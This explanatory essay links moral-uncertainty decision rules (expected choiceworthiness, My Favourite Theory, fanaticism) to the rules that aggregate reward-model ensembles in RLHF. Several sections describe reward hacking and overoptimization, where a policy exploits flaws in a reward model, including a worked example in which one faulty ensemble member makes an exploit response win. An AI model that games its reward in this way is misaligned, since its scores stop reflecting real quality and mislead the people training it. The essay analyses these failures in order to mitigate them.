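# Moral uncertainty and the aggregation of reward models

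## Moral uncertainty and reward model ensembles

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what morality requires, as distinct from uncertainty about the facts of a situation. A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to an AI system's response. Engineers fit reward models to human or AI judgements, then use the scores to train language models. Ethicists studying moral uncertainty and computer scientists studying reward models have run into a similar problem, mostly without reference to each other's work. A morally uncertain person has to act even though the theories they find plausible rate the available actions differently. An engineer who has trained several reward models gets several scores for the same response and needs a single number to train on. Both fields have proposed rules for turning many ratings into one decision, and in a few cases the rules are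 the same formula under different names.

### Deciding under moral uncertainty

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes a case in which Alice has £20 and could either go out for a good meal or buy four insecticide-treated bed nets, which would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows every relevant fact about what the money would do, but she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she can't tell whether she has a duty to give the money away or may spend it on dinner.

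MacAskill and colleagues think nearly everyone should have doubts of this kind. Ethics is difficult, and equally thoughtful people disagree about it. People are also badly overconfident in areas where psychologists can test them. Subjects who say they are 98% certain of an answer are wrong about 30% of the time. Nobody can test moral beliefs this way, but it would be surprising if people weren't overconfident about them too.

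In the seventeenth century, Catholic theologians argued about how to act under moral uncertainty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Jansenists held that one must avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong. The more permissive Jesuits allowed an action if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. The modern literature is small by comparison, and most of it has appeared since Ted Lockhart's 2000 book.

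A *credence* is a degree of belief in a moral theory, from 0 to 1, and a person's credences sum to 1 over the theories under consideration. *Choiceworthiness* is how strong the reasons for an option are according to one theory. *Expected choiceworthiness* is the average of an option's choiceworthiness over the theories, weighted by credence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice has credence 0.3 in a demanding theory on which the nets score 10 and the dinner 0, and credence 0.7 in a lenient theory on which the nets score 0 and the dinner 1. The nets then have an expected choiceworthiness of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3, and the dinner has 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. Alice would buy the nets if she maximised expected choiceworthiness, but she would go to the restaurant if she acted on the theory she finds more likely.

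MacAskill and colleagues use the word *appropriate* for the right choice under moral uncertainty. One option is more appropriate than another if a rational and morally conscientious agent with the decision-maker's options and beliefs would prefer it. Just as a sensible bet can lose, an appropriate option can be wrong according to the true moral theory.

Alice's sum assumes that both theories score options in the same units. But in many theories, as with temperature scales, one can multiply all the scores by a positive constant, or add a constant to them all, and still have the same theory. Someone could therefore rewrite the lenient theory with the dinner at 10, which would give the dinner an expected score of 7 and reverse the verdict. Two theories have *unit comparability* if a given difference in score represents the same difference in value in both, or if there is a known exchange rate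 between them. They have *level comparability* if absolute scores can be compared too, so that one can say an option is better on one theory than another option is on the other. Alice's average needs only unit comparability, because adding 5 to both of the lenient theory's scores would raise the expected scores of the nets and the dinner by the same amount and leave their order unchanged.

Philosophers also judge decision rules by how they handle awkward cases, often in terms of dominance and fanaticism. *Dominance* requires not choosing an option that every theory ranks below another available option. *Fanaticism* occurs when a theory with tiny credence determines the choice because its stakes are enormous. If Alice had a credence of only 0.001 in the demanding theory, but that theory gave the nets a score of a million, the nets would have an expected score of 1,000 and the dinner just under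 1.

Some philosophers reject the idea that decisions should take moral uncertainty into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "externalism" for the view that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and the person's beliefs about ordinary facts, but not on their moral beliefs. Brian Weatherson argues that a person who tracks moral probabilities cares about "rightness" as such, when they should care about the things that matter morally. Elizabeth Harman argues that if moral beliefs changed what people ought to do, moral ignorance would excuse them, and she thinks it doesn't. Brian Hedden thinks nobody will ever solve the problem of comparing scores across theories. The usual reply is that people still have to make decisions, and they can't simply look up the true principles.

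### Training on comparisons

Reward models exist because many tasks have no formula for success. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot scrambling an egg. People can recognise a well-scrambled egg, but it isn't clear how to write that goal as a function of the robot's sensors. They instead had a person watch two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better one. A neural network learned to assign scores that would predict those picks, and the agent trained on the scores. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

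Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, carries the idea over to language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introductory book with a latest version from November 2026, calls it "a crucial tool" for building current systems. The raw material is a *preference pair*: a prompt, a response that a judge preferred, and a response that the judge rejected. To turn pairs into scores, engineers usually adopt the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952. For a prompt x, responses y₁ and y₂, and a reward function r, it sets

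P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The chance that a judge prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when the response leads by 1 point, and about 95% when it leads by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the estimated chance that one beats the other. During training, the engineer adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula.

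*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces the formula as a modelling assumption, so using it doesn't require believing that people really choose this way. Christiano and colleagues loosened the assumption by supposing that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

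Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that, because a reward model's predictions depend only on differences between scores, adding a constant to all of its scores for a given prompt leaves the predictions unchanged. This is harmless with a single model, but the models in an ensemble may each have drifted to a different constant, and then comparing their scores to find the lowest is meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues address this by adding a small term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each preference pair towards a sum of zero.

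Once there is a reward model, engineers have two main ways to use it. *Best-of-n* leaves the language model alone: it samples n responses to a prompt, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In this setting the model being trained is the *policy*, which one can think of as a probability distribution over responses, and training looks for the policy π that maximises

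E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The expectation is the average reward over prompts and the policy's own responses. The *KL penalty* grows as the policy's distribution of responses moves away from that of the starting model π₀, and the coefficient β sets its weight. Best-of-n also moves the distribution, but with a smaller KL divergence from the starting model. This divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is roughly 8.4 nats even for n = 12,500.

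### Why engineers train more than one

A reward model imitates human judgement, and a policy trained to score well will find the places where the imitation is poor. As Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) describe in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, the learned reward and the true quality of the responses usually rise together at first, but after a while the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. This is called *overoptimization*. When the policy gets its high score by exploiting a flaw in the reward model, it is called *reward hacking*. Eisenstein and colleagues found that summarisation models tuned for factual accuracy drifted towards summaries that were too short, while models tuned for summary quality drifted towards ones that were too long.

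To observe this, a researcher needs a measure of true quality, and human ratings are expensive. Gao and colleagues introduced a workaround in 2023, which Coste and colleagues adopted. A large reward model, called the gold model, stands in for the human raters. It labels the preference pairs, smaller proxy models learn from those labels, and the policy trains on the proxies while the researcher tracks the gold score. Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with up to 1.3 billion. They also ran the experiment with a quarter of the labels flipped, to match roughly how often human annotators disagree with one another.

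The best evidence for why several proxies would be safer than one is an experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 performed almost equally well on ordinary validation data. For one mid-sized group, scoring summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy was 69.3% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each had to pick the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. The preference data had not determined how to score the kind of response that ranks highest among 16. A policy trained on any one of these models will absorb that model's quirks, but if the others have different quirks, their scores can help detect the problem.

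An *ensemble* is a set of reward models that score the same response, and an *aggregation rule* is the formula that turns their scores into one reward or one choice. Reward modelling has used ensembles from the start, when Christiano and colleagues (2017) normalised each predictor separately and averaged the results. Engineers still build them. For example, *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a system for ranking slates of items that scores each candidate with an ensemble and subtracts a penalty when the members disagree.

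### Putting reward models in the place of theories

In a reward model ensemble, each reward model corresponds to a moral theory, and its weight in the aggregation rule corresponds to credence in that theory. Responses correspond to options, and the score a model gives a response corresponds to the option's choiceworthiness. The appropriate choice is the response with the highest aggregated reward.

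Best-of-n fits this almost exactly, since the rule picks one of n samples. Reinforcement learning fits a little less well. RLHF research commonly treats the prompt as a single situation and the whole response as a single action, so there is still something like one choice among options. But the KL penalty makes the trained policy a compromise. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) sets out the ideal policy, which multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, so high-reward responses become more frequent while the others keep some probability.

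The weights are also somewhat suspect. A credence is supposed to reflect how plausible a theory is, but ensemble members generally get equal weight because nobody has grounds to prefer one random seed to another.

By 2017, researchers in machine ethics had proposed that designers respond to disagreement among moral philosophers by building machines that are themselves uncertain about morality, and had developed a computational framework for doing so. The closest published link to reward modelling is *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, by Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), who treat a theory's choiceworthiness function as the counterpart of a reward function. They write the reward for a morally uncertain agent as the credence-weighted sum R = Σ Cᵢ Wᵢ, where Cᵢ is the credence in theory i and Wᵢ its choiceworthiness, and suggest that credences could come from the designer's beliefs or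 from a survey of the people affected. They trained agents in small grid worlds based on trolley problems, which are dilemmas about whether to harm one person to save several.

Later work extends the formal treatment. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) defines a "moral consideration" as a source of morally relevant information in a planning problem, and presents it as a generalisation of a reward function. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, let the weight of a moral perspective depend on the situation. Consequentialist views, for instance, assume that an agent can predict the effects of its actions, which it often can't. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) starts from people instead of theories, and models a society's moral variety as a small number of classes with distinct moral preferences.

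The work above concerns moral views that someone has deliberately turned into functions. The engineering papers on ensembles don't draw on ethics. Hahami and colleagues, for example, show without using moral theory that three of the common aggregation rules are limits or approximations of a single expression. The table below therefore contains two kinds of pairing between philosophical proposals and engineering formulas. Where it names Ecoffet and Lehman, they proposed the match, or at least the rule, for reward functions in general. "Inference" marks a pairing that no author proposed and that rests only on resemblance.

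| Philosophical proposal | Nearest engineering rule | Origin of the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory: follow the theory with the highest credence | Use the single best reward model | Inference |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | Mean rule: reward equals the average of the ensemble's scores | Ecoffet and Lehman |
| Maximin: choose the option whose lowest score on any theory is highest | Minimum rule: reward equals the lowest score in the ensemble | Inference |
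| Risk aversion about which theory is true | Variance penalty: reward equals the mean minus a constant times the variance of the scores across models | Inference |
| A milder or stronger degree of the same caution | Soft minimum: a smooth rule with one parameter that moves between the mean and the minimum | Inference |
| Variance voting: rescale each theory so that its scores have equal variance across options, then add them by credence | Normalise each reward model's scores, then average | Ecoffet and Lehman |
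| My Favourite Option: choose the option most likely to be right | Each reward model votes for its top response | Inference |
| Borda voting: give each option points for its rank on each theory | Add up each response's rank points across reward models | Inference |
| Moral parliament that votes | Nash voting: each theory spends a fixed budget of votes | Ecoffet and Lehman for the rule, inference for the parliament |
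| Moral parliament that bargains | Maximise the product of each model's gain over the disagreement point | Inference |

A moral parliament is an imagined assembly in which delegates for moral theories bargain or vote, with each theory given seats in proportion to the credence it holds. The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Coste and colleagues call the minimum rule worst-case optimization and the variance penalty uncertainty-weighted optimization. Hahami and colleagues identify the soft minimum with the entropic risk measure, a standard quantity in the mathematics of risk.

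Variance voting and the variance penalty are easy to confuse, but they have little in common besides the word "variance". Variance voting rescales each theory's scores according to how widely they vary across the options, so that no theory gets extra influence from using bigger numbers. The variance penalty lowers a response's score based on how much the reward models' scores for that response differ.

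Engineers treat using a single reward model as an aggregation rule, though it may seem too trivial to count as one. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) includes "best-single" among the six rules it compares, alongside the mean, the minimum and an uncertainty penalty. Externalism has no row because its counterpart would be to train on the true reward regardless of the reward models' scores, and engineers build reward models because they have no direct access to the true reward.

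One difference between the fields affects every row. Alice's two theories disagree about what matters, but the members of a typical ensemble don't differ in that way. Coste and colleagues trained theirs on identical data with identical settings and changed only the random seed, which alters the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), which uses a version of the minimum rule, treats each member as an independent estimate of one true reward. Disagreement within such an ensemble may reflect only estimation error. If all the annotators shared a moral blind spot, five reward models trained on their answers would probably share it too, and their agreement would look like confidence. *OneTrans-GSR* states more generally that bias common to all the members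 "remains uncorrected".

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, separate descriptive uncertainty, which concerns the world, from moral uncertainty, which concerns moral principles. They also distinguish three uses of an aggregation formula. *Value aggregation* combines different morally relevant considerations, such as privacy and truthfulness, into one evaluation. *Social aggregation* combines the preferences of different people. *Uncertainty aggregation*, which they define as a probability-weighted sum, combines evaluations across possible circumstances and moral theories. An engineer could build an ensemble for any of these purposes, with one reward model per value, per group of annotators, or per random seed. The code that averages the scores would look the same in each case, but the engineer would be in Alice's position only if the ensemble's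 members represented rival moral views.

### Three responses and three rules

An ensemble has three equally weighted reward models, each of which scores the same three responses to a prompt: A, B and C. Let Rᵢ be model i's score for a response and k the number of models. The mean rule sets the reward at (1/k) Σ Rᵢ, and the minimum rule sets it at the smallest Rᵢ. The variance penalty subtracts λ times the variance from the mean, where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Here λ is 0.5, the value that Coste and colleagues found to work best for best-of-n.

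| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 0 | **8** | 0 | 32 | −8 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | **4** |
| C | 5 | 5 | 11 | 7 | **5** | 8 | 3 |

For response A, the scores 12, 12 and 0 average 8. They differ from that average by 4, 4 and 8, so the variance is (16 + 16 + 64)/3 = 32, and the penalised reward is 8 − 16 = −8. Response B has no variance and keeps its mean of 4. Response C has a mean of 7 and a variance of (4 + 4 + 16)/3 = 8, so its penalised reward is 3. The variance penalty therefore picks B, while the mean rule picks A and the minimum rule picks C. Some authors, including Hahami and colleagues, divide by k − 1 instead of k when they estimate the variance. That would lower A to −16 and C to 1, but B would still rank first.

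## Averaging by expected choiceworthiness

To maximise expected choiceworthiness, Alice needs a credence in each theory and a score for each option under each theory, with all the scores in the same unit. She could avoid most of this work by acting on the theory she finds most plausible. MacAskill and colleagues argue for averaging partly by showing the problems with such shortcuts.

### My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option

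Under *My Favourite Theory*, an option is appropriate if it is permissible according to the theory the decision-maker has most credence in. In its simplest form, the rule handles ties badly. Someone split 50:50 between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view could sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday, because each act is permissible on one of his two favourite theories. The rule can also violate dominance. If the favourite theory permits both A and B while a less likely theory forbids only B, the rule still allows B, even though A carries no moral risk.

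Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman fixed both problems by adding clauses. An agent whose favourite theories are tied is not allowed to switch to the one they violated most recently. If the favourite theory permits every option, the agent follows the next most credible theory.

A harder problem for My Favourite Theory is that its verdict depends on how theories are counted. Suppose Sophie has 40% credence in a non-consequentialist theory that forbids killing one person to save ten, and 60% in a utilitarian theory that requires it. Under My Favourite Theory, she should kill. She then learns that there are two slightly different versions of her utilitarian theory, and she assigns 30% to each. The non-consequentialist theory is now her favourite, so she should refrain, even though both versions of utilitarianism still favour killing and her total credence in them is still 60%.

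Gustafsson and Torpman reply that two theories count as one only if the agent is certain she will never face a situation where they give different prescriptions. MacAskill and colleagues think this makes the problem worse. Their example is Tracy, who is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. She doesn't know how much more, so she gives 1% credence to each of 98 versions, and the remaining 2% to utilitarianism. Utilitarianism is then her favourite theory, so she follows it even when the other 98 theories all recommend the opposite.

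A credence-weighted average avoids this problem, because splitting a theory splits its credence and leaves the sum unchanged. An equally weighted ensemble of reward models does not. If an engineer adds four near-copies of one member to an ensemble of five, the combined weight of that member and its copies rises from a fifth of the total to five ninths. For the weights to behave like credences, the member and its copies would have to share the member's original weight.

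*My Favourite Option* picks the option most likely to be permissible, without counting theories. It gives the sensible answer in Tracy's case but ignores how much is at stake. Suppose A is permissible and B slightly wrong on a theory with 51% credence, while A is gravely wrong and B permissible on a theory with 49%. Both shortcuts select A, accepting a 49% chance of a grave wrong to avoid a 51% chance of a minor one. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, compares attention to moral stakes with wearing a seatbelt, because a crash is unlikely but would matter far more than the inconvenience.

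In the case of Susan and the medicine, Susan has three options and is evenly split on whether chimpanzee welfare matters morally. The invented scores below are 0 for a permissible act, −1 for a slightly wrong one and −100 for an extremely wrong one.

| Option | If chimpanzees don't matter (50%) | If chimpanzees matter (50%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −100 | −50 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −1 |
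| C | −100 | 0 | −50 |

Both shortcuts allow A and C and rule out B. MacAskill and colleagues think B is clearly the appropriate choice, since either alternative risks a grave wrong. Averaging also selects B. Susan should therefore choose the one option she is certain is wrong. This follows from taking both theories seriously, though it sounds paradoxical, and it means that a rule that always picks some theory's top option can't be right.

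The same thing can happen with two reward models and three responses. If each model's vote went to its highest-scoring response, B would get no votes, but the mean rule would select it. Averaging finds this compromise, though advocates of bargaining object that it misses others.

### Treating moral uncertainty like any other

Susan's case supports giving weight to stakes, but it doesn't show that one should multiply scores by credences and add them up. To support that step, MacAskill and colleagues draw an analogy with uncertainty about facts. The standard account there is expected utility theory, which weights each outcome by its probability. People are uncertain about biology, elections and the weather, and nobody uses a different decision theory for each, so it would be arbitrary to make an exception for morality.

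Moral truths, if there are any, are necessary truths, but that doesn't seem to justify an exception. Mathematical truths are necessary too, and we can still assign probabilities to mathematical claims. Suppose someone offers a bet that pays $1 if the 1,000th decimal digit of π is a 7. A person who hasn't worked out the digit should have a credence of about 0.1 that it is a 7, so 10 cents is a fair price for the bet.

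The other argument concerns someone who can't tell which kind of uncertainty she has. Sophie is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is sure that she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person, but she isn't sure whether chickens are persons. She may be missing a fact about what chickens can experience, or she may be unsure which capacities make something a person in the moral sense, and she has no idea which. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different rules, Sophie might need to spend considerable effort working out which kind she had before she could decide whether to eat chicken, which seems absurd.

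The argument is that moral and empirical uncertainty should be treated alike, and it supports the plain average only if expected utility theory is also assumed. MacAskill and colleagues say they are open to a risk-weighted version, provided that it is also the right account of empirical uncertainty. A philosopher who thinks caution is rational when the facts are unknown could therefore accept the argument from Sophie's case and still reject the plain average.

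Some critics find the rule too demanding. Peter Singer has argued that people in rich countries must give away much of their income, and nearly everyone agrees that giving is at least permissible, so even a small credence in Singer's conclusion might seem enough to require giving. Defenders reply that a decision-maker should also have some credence in views that favor keeping the money, so the answer depends on the size of the stakes. Saving a child's life costs about $3,200. MacAskill and colleagues judge that it would be wrong to refuse to spend that sum on a one-in-ten chance of saving a drowning child, but they are much less sure at one in a hundred. On that rough basis, giving is appropriate for someone with a credence of at least 10% in Singer's view, and keeping the money may be appropriate below 1%.

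In *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, van de Poel (2025) raises a newer objection, that averaging can leave a government without a moral reason to give citizens for its decision. A government deciding on a pandemic lockdown might have a credence of 0.3 in utilitarianism, 0.5 in a theory that protects the most vulnerable, and 0.2 in a libertarian theory. On one set of invented scores, a full lockdown has an expected choiceworthiness of 31, while a partial lockdown and no lockdown have 26 each. If citizens ask why the schools are shut, the government can only show them the calculation. Under My Favourite Theory, it could have answered that the lockdown protects the vulnerable.

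This objection seems only half right. The sum does show where the support comes from, since 25 of the 31 points come from the theory about the vulnerable and the other 6 from utilitarianism. But the government can't explain why a point on one theory should count as much as a point on another. This problem of comparable units affects every version of the average.

### What training on a mean reward does

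The engineering counterpart is the mean rule, R̄(x, y) = Σ wᵢ Rᵢ(x, y), where the weights wᵢ are credences that sum to 1.

If, as the argument about Sophie's chicken suggests, the source of uncertainty doesn't affect which rule is right, an engineer can average an ensemble without knowing whether its members disagree because of estimation error or, like Alice's theories, about what is valuable. But Alice chooses between two options, whereas training searches an enormous number of responses for those with a high average, and such a search tends to find responses whose scores are mistakenly high.

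Under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the ideal policy for any reward r is

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, describe this as logarithmic pooling, a way of merging probability distributions by taking a weighted geometric average. In their account the starting policy merges with a distribution based on the reward.

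One more step, an inference from their formula, shows how the reward models merge with each other. Let πᵢ be the ideal policy for model i alone, with the same π₀ and β, so that πᵢ is proportional to π₀ · exp(Rᵢ/β). Because the weights sum to 1, π₀ equals the product of the terms π₀^wᵢ. Putting the mean reward into the formula then gives

π\* ∝ π₀ · exp( Σ wᵢRᵢ / β ) = Π [ π₀ · exp(Rᵢ/β) ]^wᵢ ∝ Π πᵢ^wᵢ.

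The best policy for the mean reward is therefore proportional to the weighted geometric mean of the policies that the members would produce separately.

A geometric mean is small if any of its factors is tiny, so one very low score acts as a partial veto. Suppose two responses, P and Q, are equally likely before training, β = 1, and three models have equal weight. All three give Q a score of 0. Models 1 and 2 give P a score of 3, and model 3 gives it −12. A policy trained on model 1 or model 2 alone would produce P about 95% of the time, and one trained on model 3 alone would produce it about six times in a million. Picking one of these three policies at random for each prompt would produce P 64% of the time, but a policy trained on the mean reward, which is −2 for P, would produce it only 12% of the time. If model 3's score for P were −21, the mean-reward policy would produce P less than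 1% of the time, while the random mixture would still produce it 64% of the time.

The veto is partial because high enough scores from the other models can override it. If models 1 and 2 gave P a score of 9 instead of 3, its mean would be 2 even with the −12, and the policy would produce it 88% of the time. Conversely, an enormous score for P from model 3 would make Q's probability under π₃ nearly zero, which amounts to a veto on every response except P.

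This result depends on the training method. Vojnovic and Yun analyse Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero. GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Its penalty also takes a different form, and the resulting policy isn't a geometric mean. With groups of two, only the order of the two rewards matters, so a lead of 0.1 has the same effect as a lead of 1,000. If an engineer averages the ensemble first and then applies GRPO, one member with a huge score can still determine which response ranks higher, but it can't make the update larger.

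### Fanaticism

Makins describes a lottery winner who has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory and 0.6 in a theory that favours close relatives. Under the impartial theory, a gift to the Malaria Consortium has a choiceworthiness of 1,000 and a gift to family has 10. Under the other theory, the values are 40 and 60. The charity therefore has an expected choiceworthiness of 424, compared with 40 for family, even though the winner thinks it more likely that the money should go to family. Many people would accept that result, but it is harder to accept with more extreme numbers. Makins treats sensitivity to stakes and "swamping" by an improbable theory as two aspects of the same feature.

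*Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) gives a numerical example. An agent has a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory on which one option scores 10 and another scores 5, and a credence of 0.00001 in a fanatical theory on which they score 5 and 1,000,000. The expected scores are about 10 and 15, so the agent should take the second option despite being almost certain that it is worse.

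Averaging also has trouble with infinite stakes. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does slight harm. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism and has a 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, so his expected score for lying is minus infinity. But he should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong, so refusing to lie scores minus infinity too. MacAskill and colleagues say this "simply breaks" the rule, because nearly every option has some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong, which makes its average undefined.

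A few philosophers accept the fanatical verdict, at least for finite stakes. Wilkinson (2020) defends it in *In defence of fanaticism*, using a choice between saving one more life for certain and a tiny chance of creating perhaps trillions of blissful lives. *Introduction to Expected Value Fanaticism* points out that refusing such gambles means giving up other very plausible principles.

Fanaticism has a counterpart in reward modelling, which follows from the arithmetic of the mean. In a hypothetical example, one faulty reward model has a weight of 0.01 and the rest of the ensemble has a combined weight of 0.99.

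| Response | Score from the rest (weight 0.99) | Score from the faulty model (weight 0.01) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Exploit | 2 | 1,000 | 11.98 |

The exploit ranks first as soon as the faulty score exceeds 602. Doug considers the theory with extreme stakes from the start. Here, the exploit may be unknown to everyone until the optimiser finds it by searching for high rewards, because such responses never appear in the preference data. A huge error in the negative direction would do less damage, because the policy would lose one good response and training would move on to others.

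The starting model offers some protection that Doug lacks. Suppose it produces the exploit a millionth as often as the sound answer. In the ideal policy, the exploit is then 10⁻⁶ · exp(3.98/β) times as likely as the sound answer, which is about 0.00005 when β = 1. The exploit becomes more likely than the sound answer once β falls below about 0.29. Best-of-16 would almost never sample the exploit. An ensemble is therefore most vulnerable to a fanatical member under heavy optimisation with a weak KL penalty.

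### Bounding or rescaling the scores

MacAskill and colleagues mainly respond that fanaticism isn't special to ethics. Tiny chances of enormous value also cause trouble for expected utility theory, and whatever solves the problem there should solve it here. Baker tries several candidate solutions and doubts that any of them carries over.

The most familiar remedy is to limit how large a score can be. Baker uses the function U(x) = 100 · tanh(x/100), which hardly changes small scores but never rises above 100. In the fanatical case above, the million becomes 100, the expected scores become roughly 9.97 and 5, and the moderate theory's choice has the higher expected score. Applying the same function to each reward model's scores before averaging would give the exploit a mean of about 3 and the sound answer about 8. Applying it after averaging would leave the exploit ahead.

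However, the function erases real differences in stakes near the limit. If one theory puts 100,000 at stake and another puts 10,000, the function turns both into 100. An agent with credences of 0.49 in the first theory and 0.51 in the second would then side with the second, although ten times as much is at stake on the first. Baker adds that some moral theories have no upper limit. According to total utilitarianism, adding another happy person to the world is just as good however many already exist, and someone with any credence in that theory can't simply stipulate a limit. Such an agent should also be unsure whether so much caution is justified. If they average over the bounded and unbounded rules, the unbounded rule reintroduces the enormous numbers.

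These drawbacks look smaller for reward models. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a judge would prefer a response with a 10-point lead 99.995% of the time. A 1,000-point lead implies nearly the same rate, so human comparisons could hardly distinguish the two. Limiting the scores therefore loses little information from the data, although too low a limit would stop the policy from learning the difference between a good response and an excellent one. An engineer can also read the response that exploits a faulty model and discard that model. Baker considers a similar move in ethics, ignoring theories that one knows to be false, but rejects it because nobody knows that every high-stakes moral theory is false.

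Normalisation, the other common reply, rescales each theory's scores so that they all have the same spread across the options. This stops the exploit. With only two options, every theory that isn't indifferent has the same gap between them, so the exploit gets 1% of the weight and the sound answer gets 99%. But the option with more total credence would then win any two-way choice, whatever the original stakes, just as it does under My Favourite Option. Baker rejects normalisation because it prevents fanaticism by making the rule insensitive to stakes.

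MacAskill and colleagues have two further suggestions for absolutist theories. One is to treat absolutism as only ranking options, without measuring how much better one is than another, and to combine it with other theories by a voting rule. The other is to be unsure about the exchange rate between theories. Perhaps utilitarianism and absolutism agree on how bad a lie is, and absolutism treats saving a life as infinitely less important than that. Utilitarianism then has the infinite stakes, and Doug should lie. Lying comes out ahead if he has just one 99th as much credence in this version of utilitarianism as in absolutism. They admit that the other exchange rate seems more natural, so this suggestion requires giving some credence to a comparison that they find less plausible.

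### Expected choiceworthiness in working systems

Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, built an early language system on this rule. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a language model that classifies text instead of writing it, on three sets of moral judgements labelled utilitarianism, deontology and virtue. Each resulting model scored a described action. For virtue, the system found which of 695 character traits best fitted the action, then scored the action by how positive or negative that trait word was. They gave the three theories equal credence, partly because a survey of philosophers had found 32% support for consequentialism, 31% for deontology and 37% for virtue ethics.

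Takeshita and colleagues divided each model's scores by their standard deviation before averaging. An earlier proposal measured that spread over a general set of representative actions, but such a set is hard to choose, so they used only the actions being compared. The same choice would matter for an ensemble with a faulty member. If an engineer measures the spread on ordinary responses before training begins, the faulty model looks normal, and dividing by that spread barely reduces its later score of 1,000. Measuring the spread over the responses being compared would reduce that score much more.

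They asked three doctoral students in philosophy to compare the system with Delphi, a model trained on common-sense moral judgements, and reported that its output was at least as appropriate as that of existing methods. The evidence is thin. The test covered 20 pairs of actions, and the training labels came from crowdworkers who, for the utilitarian set, rated only the well-being of the person described and not that of everyone affected. They also did not use the system to train a policy, so there is little evidence of how the average holds up under optimisation.

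Later work has made the weighting depend on the situation, or dropped it. *MET* (2026), a method for moral reasoning in several languages, prompts a language model to select a way of handling moral uncertainty for each case. The options include committing to one framework, choosing the most probable answer, maximising expected value, and avoiding the most harmful outcome. Each is described in one sentence, so a model could select expected value without writing down a credence. The planner in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* ranks theories by priority instead of averaging them, and a higher theory's concerns always come before a lower one's. This prevents a low-priority theory from swamping the others, but it also means that a large gain on one theory can never outweigh a small loss on a higher one.

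Szabo and Modgil keep the average but let the credences vary, both between situations and between the actions available in one situation. Their example is a firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a blockaded country. It can save scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right. Act utilitarianism, which judges each action by its consequences, scores the left room 1 and the right room 0. Two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and otherwise calculates consequences, scores them 4 and 3. The initial credences are 0.6 in act utilitarianism and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism.

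Because the robot has little computing power, Szabo and Modgil multiply the credence in a theory by 0.1 wherever its score for a room has to be calculated. The only exception is the two-level theory's score for the right room, which comes from a rule about saving lives. They then rescale the credences to sum to 1 for each room. For the left room, the credences remain 0.6 in the other theory and 0.4 in the two-level theory, but for the right room they become about 0.13 and 0.87. The left room then averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2, and the right room 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61, so the robot goes right even though both theories score the left room higher.

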